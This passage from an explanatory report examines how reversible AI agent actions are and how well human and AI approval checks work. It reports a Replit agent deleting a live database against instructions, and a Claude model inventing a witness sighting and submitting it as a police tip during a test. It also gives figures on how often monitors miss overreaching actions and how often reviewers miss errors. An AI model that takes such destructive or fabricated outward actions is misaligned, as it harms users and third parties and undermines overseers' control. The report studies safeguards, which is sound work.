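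This also shows the risk of asking a model to judge whether an action can be undone. The agents of mid-2025 were much weaker than today's, but even a better model can't account for a backup without access to information about it. The company that stores the data should show users which earlier versions they can restore, without relying on the agent's report.

Lemkin's instruction failed because the agent still had permission to change the live database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would automatically keep development databases separate from live ones. With that separation, the same mistake would have destroyed only test data.

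### A false tip to the police

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, submitted a tip through a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and nobody noticed for more than two months, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic was running an automated test in which the model invented and carried out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages.

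The model wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, but the page contained no description of a suspect. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the model had instructions never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but that these instructions "did not rule out form submissions".

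The police site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to detectives. Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September, 72 days later, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). Anthropic told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*. The police first learned of the tip then, 81 days after the model sent it, and called the delay unacceptable.

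Whether the tip was reversible depended on when someone found it. While it sat unread among the spam, the police could delete it with no further harm. If a detective had read it in July, they might have spent days looking for a witness who didn't exist, or questioned someone who lived on that street. Discarding the tip in October would not have recovered that time or undone the questioning.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) says that this case and similar ones had minimal real-world impact. In this case, that was because the police's spam filter caught the tip, not because of Anthropic's oversight. Anthropic had a complete record of the tip from the start, but nobody looked at it in time, so the record would not have protected the investigation if the filter had let the tip through.

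The wording of the instructions also mattered. A false tip doesn't delete or damage anything, so a model could easily classify it as not "destructive". IMDA's list of irreversible actions includes sending communications, so under that list the tip would have needed a person's approval. "Irreversible" is the better criterion for an agent that deals with outsiders. It also covers harmless messages, but a company can exempt particular kinds of message after considering them.

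Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

### What approval prompts can catch

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users accept 93% of its permission requests, and warns of alert fatigue. The figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the requests may have been fine. But someone who approves a complicated database command in two seconds probably hasn't read it. IMDA suggests tracking how often people reject or change an agent's actions and how long they take to decide.

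Better approval requests can help. CodeBuddy explains complicated commands and their side effects in plain language, and IMDA recommends short requests that state the risk. For the riskiest actions, an organisation could also ask the reviewer to write down a reason before approving or refusing.

Another option is to let a second AI model approve actions, as Claude Code does in auto mode. A quick first check stops any action that looks doubtful, and a slower second check reconsiders those actions. Anthropic tested this on 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents and on 52 real cases where an agent had gone further than the user wanted.

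| | Ordinary actions wrongly blocked | Overreaching actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| **First check alone** | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| **Both checks** | 0.4% | 17% |

The complete system catches about 83% of overreaching actions, but the test had only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 91%. The cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so the test excludes mistakes that nobody noticed. The second model was Sonnet 4.6, which Anthropic has since replaced with stronger versions.

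In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the second model recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a request to "clean up" proposed changes doesn't clearly authorise an agent to overwrite the project's history. A human reviewer who understood the command but not what the user had asked for would have the same problem.

A company could choose between the two versions according to whether an action is reversible. Adding the second check prevents many needless interruptions but lets through more than twice as many overreaching actions. If only eight actions in 1,000 are irreversible, using the strict first check alone for those eight would add at most eight questions for the user. That seems worthwhile, since it would stop more of the mistakes that nobody can undo. For reversible actions, the complete system is probably the better choice.

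### Undo, staging and delay

An approval prompt requires someone to pay attention when the agent is about to act. Other safeguards give people more time. Undo lets them reverse an action after it has taken effect. With staging, the agent works on a copy, and a person decides later whether to apply the changes to the real system. With delayed execution, the agent schedules an action that takes effect after a set time unless someone cancels it.

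Delaying an irreversible action can make it reversible until the delay ends. Suppose an agent writes 1,000 emails to customers each day, and ten contain a serious mistake. An employee who spends 30 seconds approving each email needs more than eight hours and, at that pace, catches perhaps five of the ten. If the company instead holds every email for two hours, software can pick out 40 unusual ones for the employee to read carefully, which takes 80 minutes at two minutes each. If those 40 include seven of the mistakes and the employee catches 80% of them, the company stops five or six of the ten on average.

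The figures are invented, and the result depends on how many mistakes the software flags. If it flags only four of the ten, the employee stops about three, and having the employee approve every email would have been safer. Every customer also waits two hours longer for an email, which may be fine if it is a newsletter but not if it is a reply about a stolen card.

Another weakness of delay is that the action goes ahead if nobody responds. When a reviewer is ill or overloaded, an approval system stops working and people complain, but a delay system keeps sending emails and seems to be working normally. A company could prevent this by cancelling irreversible actions that nobody has looked at, but the delay would then become an approval requirement.

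Staging works better than separate approval requests when an agent makes many connected changes. A reviewer who sees 200 changes to a price list together may more easily notice that the agent has moved every decimal point. But they may also approve the whole list after checking the first ten. The real system can also change before the staged changes are applied, so changes that were correct when the agent made them may no longer be.

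A copy also takes work to maintain. Anthropic describes running Claude Code in an isolated environment as safe but demanding, because someone has to configure each new capability and the isolation breaks down when a task needs the network. Some actions can't be usefully tested in a copy. For example, a test environment can't show an agent how a supplier will respond to its message.

The two incidents show how differently these safeguards can work.

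| Safeguard | Replit deletion | False police tip |
|---|---|---|
| **Approval** | Would probably have prevented it, if the software had enforced it | Would have worked only if someone read each form before the test submitted it |
| **Undo** | Restored the data | Couldn't have undone a detective's work on the tip |
| **Staging** | Would have limited the deletion to test data | Would have sent the tip to a copy of the site |
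| **Delay** | Might have worked, because Lemkin was following the agent's work | Would have needed to last 72 days |

Of the four, only staging would have worked in both cases even if nobody had noticed the mistake. Both companies adopted it afterwards. Replit separated its databases, and Anthropic disconnected its tests from the internet, which made them less realistic. That is acceptable for a test, but a business whose agent deals with customers can't disconnect it from them.

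Such a business can limit the agent's actions in advance. Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data company in IMDA's case studies, uses an agent to run its payroll. Each month, the human resources director sets which records the agent may use and the most it may transfer in total, and the hardware blocks anything beyond those limits. The director can then give one approval carefully instead of rushing through dozens. But a limit on the total doesn't ensure that each person is paid correctly. If the payroll is $500,000 and the director allows a 2% margin, the agent could overpay one employee by $10,000 without exceeding the limit.

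Anthropic argues that regulators shouldn't require people to approve every action an agent takes, because this would cause friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Anthropic sells agents and benefits from fewer interruptions, and its study doesn't measure how many errors approvals or interruptions prevent. Still, the 93% acceptance rate and the small share of irreversible actions support its case against requiring approval for every action. This evidence doesn't justify dropping approval for irreversible actions, because interrupting one a few seconds later is of little use. A rule could require that someone be able to stop an irreversible action before it takes effect, and let each organisation choose between approval, staging and delay. The organisation would then have to show, for example by planting mistakes, that people stop them in time.

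## Whether people rely less on AI when a decision is final

Claude Code users accept 93% of the agent's permission requests, but that figure doesn't show whether they check irreversible actions more carefully, as the reversibility rule requires. Experiments suggest that people want more control when an AI system takes a final step for them, but that reviewers with that control miss many errors.

### An email sent without asking

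In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science undergraduates use OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can read files, run commands and send messages. Each student gave it the same five tasks and rated it from 1 to 5 after each one. In the table, "Wanted approval" is how much students wanted the agent to ask before acting.

| Task | Stakes | Trust | Wanted approval | Success |
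|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a tuition deadline in a folder | Low | 3.90 | 2.85 | 4.80 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | Moderate | 3.10 | 4.65 | 3.70 |
| Compare three internship offers | Moderate | 3.95 | 2.50 | 4.70 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | Low | 3.85 | 2.55 | 4.30 |
| Check which file to submit for a grade | High | 3.80 | 2.40 | 4.80 |

Trust fell sharply only for the email, which was addressed to someone else and which the agent couldn't unsend. The submission task, which the researchers had designed to have the highest stakes, got about the same trust as the low-stakes tasks. All 20 students mentioned that the agent had sent the email without asking. One had told it to send the email but still expected it to pause first.

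This seems to fit the reversibility rule, but the researchers classed the submission task as irreversible too. In that task, the agent only identified a file, which the student could check before submitting it. In the email task, the agent took the final step itself. Pochampally and colleagues warn that the two tasks also differ in their social consequences and in whether outsiders see the result, so the study can't show which difference mattered. They call for an experiment that varies reversibility and visibility separately while holding stakes constant.

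Trust may have dropped partly because the students also thought the agent did the email less well. They rated their trust after the agent had surprised them, so an agent that showed them a draft first might have kept their trust. People who want to approve an action may also not check it carefully, and the students' ratings of how much they needed to verify the result didn't differ significantly between tasks.

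Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, separated advising from acting more clearly. They introduced 121 people to three AI advisers and asked which, if any, the participants would use in six situations, such as apologising to someone, giving money to charity or screening job candidates. Participants chose "none of them" 12% of the time when the AI would only give advice, and 38% of the time when it would act for them in the same situations. They declined an AI-written draft, which they could have edited before sending, 27% of the time, but that figure is harder to compare because the situations were different.

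The choices were hypothetical, and an action isn't irreversible just because an AI takes it. For example, a moderator can restore a comment that the AI wrongly removed. The result is better evidence that people want to keep control than that they care whether a decision is final.

### Choosing the weaker expert

People may also avoid AI when an error would be serious, even if the AI is better than the alternative. Algorithm aversion means preferring a person to an algorithm known to perform better. Filiz, Judek and colleagues (2023), in *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity*, told 143 German students that an algorithm succeeded at a task 70% of the time and a human expert 60%. Each student chose one of them for a single task and received €4 if their choice succeeded.

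When the task was driving passengers, reading MRI scans or assessing criminal case files, 50.7% chose the algorithm, compared with 70.8% when it was arranging dates, selecting recipes or forecasting the weather.

If 1,000 people made each kind of choice, 493 would pick the expert in the grave tasks, leading to about 49 more failures than if everyone had used the algorithm. In the trivial tasks, 292 would pick the expert, leading to about 29 more failures. Avoidable failures are therefore more common in the grave tasks, where they are also more serious and might include a missed tumour. The paper calls this the "tragedy of algorithm aversion".

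The six tasks also differ in other ways. For example, computers have forecast the weather for decades, while self-driving cars are much newer. Filiz, Kirchhoff and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Algorithm aversion depending on the consequences of a decision* by using one business decision and varying only the stakes. When little was at stake, 17.3% of students chose the weaker expert, compared with 30.7% when the company might not survive a mistake. With 75 students in each group, a difference of this size would arise by chance about 6% of the time if the stakes had no effect. The 2023 paper also cites conflicting earlier studies, one of which found that the seriousness of the consequences made no difference.

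Neither experiment tested finality by itself. A wrongful imprisonment and a bankruptcy are both serious and hard to undo, so the students could have been reacting to the seriousness of the outcome or to its finality.

The results also don't refute the reversibility rule, under which a person checks the AI rather than replacing it. In 100 cases the algorithm makes 30 errors. If a reviewer corrects a quarter of them and changes nothing else, the success rate rises from 70% to 77.5%. If the reviewer also overturns 15% of the 70 correct answers, it falls to 67%. An organisation that hands its irreversible decisions to a less accurate person, or to a reviewer who overturns this many correct answers, will make more irreversible mistakes than if it had used the algorithm alone.

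### Wrong advice with money at stake

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants got six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that their AI tool almost always got wrong. In three of the experiments, some participants earned 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for "I don't know".

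The table shows the results of the experiment that reminded people of these payments at every question.

| | Said "I don't know" | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No AI, no money at stake** | 32% | 28% | 40% |
| **No AI, money at stake** | 41% | 27% | 32% |
| **AI available, no money at stake** | 2% | 11% | 87% |
| **AI available, money at stake** | 8% | 16% | 76% |

The payments changed behaviour in the direction the reversibility rule recommends. People consulted the AI on an average of 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, gave more correct answers and said "I don't know" more often. But access to the AI had a much larger effect than the payments. People who were offered payments and had the AI lost an average of 6 cents per question, compared with about half a cent for those without the AI. They could have avoided any loss by saying "I don't know" every time.

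One reason may be that the AI made people much more confident. In an earlier experiment in the series, which had no payments, average confidence was 76 out of 100 with the AI and 30 without it. The payments in the later experiment didn't significantly increase the share of "I don't know" answers.

In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically, as it does for a reviewer who has to approve an AI output. In this setup, payments raised the share of correct answers from 7% to 14% and the share of "I don't know" answers from 1% to 7%, but most people still gave a wrong answer.

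Real AI advice is right far more often than the advice in this experiment. Ten cents is also a small stake, and Marcoccia and colleagues say larger stakes might have a larger effect. *Raising the Stakes* (2024) had already found that pressure to perform from possible losses of money improved people's decisions when an AI helped them spot fake reviews. These experiments raised the stakes without changing whether anyone could undo a mistake.

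### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Rules that require human approval assume that people can do the job. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 policy documents, including laws, proposals and official guidance, and argued that most of the evidence contradicts this assumption.

Some of the policies restrict decisions made without human involvement, which an agency can satisfy by adding a human signature. Others let officials override the algorithm, but this helps only if they can tell good outputs from bad ones. London police officers judged matches from a facial recognition system to be correct about three times as often as they were. American judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants, which led to more detention. The most demanding policies require "meaningful" oversight by people who understand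 the system and consider other evidence, but Green argues that explaining an algorithm's output can make people trust it more even when it is wrong.

Weak oversight can also do harm. It may reassure an agency enough to adopt an algorithm it wouldn't otherwise trust, and when something goes wrong, the blame falls on the caseworker who approved the output instead of the officials who chose the system. Green thinks officials who expect to need many overrides should improve the algorithm or stop using it.

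This argument matters most for irreversible decisions. The reversibility rule lets AI contribute to them only if a person checks first, and nobody can fully repair the errors that person misses. An organisation that would never let an AI system decide on amputations alone might let it recommend them because a surgeon has to sign off. If the surgeon nearly always agrees with the system, requiring a signature makes the organisation more willing to take the risk but does little to reduce it.

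Under Green's proposal, an agency would first have to justify using the algorithm and show evidence that its form of human oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve the plan. Green doesn't conclude that algorithms should decide alone.

### How many errors reviewers catch

More recent experiments mostly support Green's doubts. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

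Written advice causes similar problems. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors. The reviewer in the invoice example had to catch at least a quarter of the errors to be worth paying. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, another review, describes a simulation with 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice made them much more likely to reach the right answer, but wrong advice made them less accurate than they were with no advice. The review also reports that people defer more to outputs that are harder to check.

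The AI suggestions in the mammogram study were wrong far more often than a good system's would be. An AI that is usually right can still improve results overall, as in the Swedish screening trial, where radiologists found more cancers with AI. But a reviewer's job is to catch the AI's mistakes, and when the AI is wrong, its advice makes the reviewer less accurate.

Some evidence suggests that doctors are more independent in ordinary practice. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in real clinics, in which the researchers couldn't reliably tell from physicians' notes whether their patients had used the chatbot. This suggests that the physicians weren't simply copying the chatbot's assessments. However, the comparison doesn't show what they did when the chatbot was wrong, so it doesn't give a catch rate.

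### Rare errors and heavy workloads

People who review a good AI system's work rarely see an error, which may make the next one harder to catch. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete six programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed an automatic check in two others, so participants knew something was wrong, and passed the check but contained a hidden defect in the last two. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that passing the check didn't guarantee correct code.

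The participants found and fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects, or 39%. In 79% of the cases where they missed one, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Their success depended on how recently they had seen the agent fail. Right after a visible failure, they caught 12 of 24 hidden defects (50%). If one correct task came in between, they caught 1 of 11 (9%). A failure may therefore make people careful only briefly, although with only 11 cases, the true catch rate after a correct task could plausibly be as high as 41%. Two-thirds of the tasks in this experiment contained a defect. Someone who uses a reliable agent might go for days without seeing a mistake, so they could catch an even smaller share.

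Checking less can make sense when errors are rare, as in the invoice example. In a test in *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI model reviewed a financial brief with nine figures. Its instructions set penalties for look-ups and missed errors so that checking every figure was worthwhile only if the chance of an error was above 4.5%. The model checked more when the researchers told it that errors were more common, though not in the pattern the paper had predicted. The paper notes that this test is not direct evidence about people.

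If a missed error did ten times as much harm because nobody could correct it, that threshold would fall to 0.45%. The reviewer would then have to check every figure carefully even though more than 99 briefs in 100 might be fine. The coding experiment suggests people find this hard.

None of these experiments compared people who review ten outputs a day with people who review 200. Alert fatigue probably lowers the busier group's catch rate, but the experiments can't show by how much. A company could measure the difference by planting the same errors in a light week and a heavy one.

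### Training, time and authority to overrule

One reply to Green is that reviewers would do better with proper training, enough time and real power to say no.

Skill in the task seems to help. In the coding experiment, beginners caught 17% of hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. A company choosing someone to approve database commands should therefore look for knowledge of databases, not just daily use of agents.

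Feedback may also help. After the first three tasks, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how their solutions had performed, and the share of hidden defects participants caught rose from 28% to 51%. Every participant got this feedback, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. The result is still a good reason to plant errors in real work and tell reviewers which ones they missed.

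General lessons about AI look less effective. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. According to NEJM Clinician, they diagnosed six invented patients with optional help from ChatGPT, and those whose advice contained deliberate errors scored significantly lower than those whose advice was correct. Both groups had taken the course, so the trial shows that training didn't eliminate the problem but can't show whether it reduced it.

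A simple warning did little to reduce errors while people could see the AI's bad advice. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports a classification experiment in which people who saw wrong AI recommendations got 35% of those cases wrong without a warning and 32% with one. Warned people working without the AI got only 4% of the same cases wrong. The warning seemed more useful in a second phase of the experiment, where the error rates were 24% without it and 15% with it.

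Taking more time may help people catch errors. Participants in the coding experiment averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. But fixing a defect also takes time, so catching it may partly explain the longer times. To separate the two effects, an experiment would have to give some reviewers more time than others.

The authority to override an AI helps only if the person uses it well. Green acknowledges that staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many errors by an algorithm that screens reports of child neglect and abuse. The judges who detained more defendants also had the authority to override. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025) reports a field experiment at a large European savings bank in which human advisers had the final say over AI-based investment advice. Their involvement didn't make the advice worse,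 contrary to the fear that people would override good AI output.

The bank's customers were also more likely to follow advice from an adviser working with an AI than from an AI alone, especially for riskier investments. This is some evidence from outside the laboratory that people rely less on AI alone when they have more to lose. Adding a person therefore makes customers trust the advice more, even if that person catches no errors. If the adviser approves everything, customers take more risk on the AI's advice than they would have without the adviser.

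### Testing reversibility by itself

None of these experiments changed only whether a decision could be undone. The students' email differed from their other tasks in several ways, the business decision varied in seriousness, and the film questions varied in price. People may therefore respond to danger, to other people seeing the result or to losing control, and hardly at all to whether the decision is final.

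A better experiment could ask people to approve the same AI-written emails, some with planted errors, to the same customers. Half of the participants would have an hour to recall each email before the customer could read it, and the other half wouldn't. To keep the stakes constant, an error that reached a customer would have the same consequences for both groups. The researchers could measure how long people read each email, how many errors they caught, and how much they said they trusted the AI. A second version could vary whether anyone outside the company would see the email.

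The result would matter in practice because people may check less carefully when they know they can undo a mistake. Suppose reviewers catch 40% of errors when an action is final but 25% when they have an undo button. If somebody notices a fifth of the remaining errors in time to reverse them, another 15% of all errors are corrected. The total is 40% in both cases, so the undo button would prevent no additional harm.
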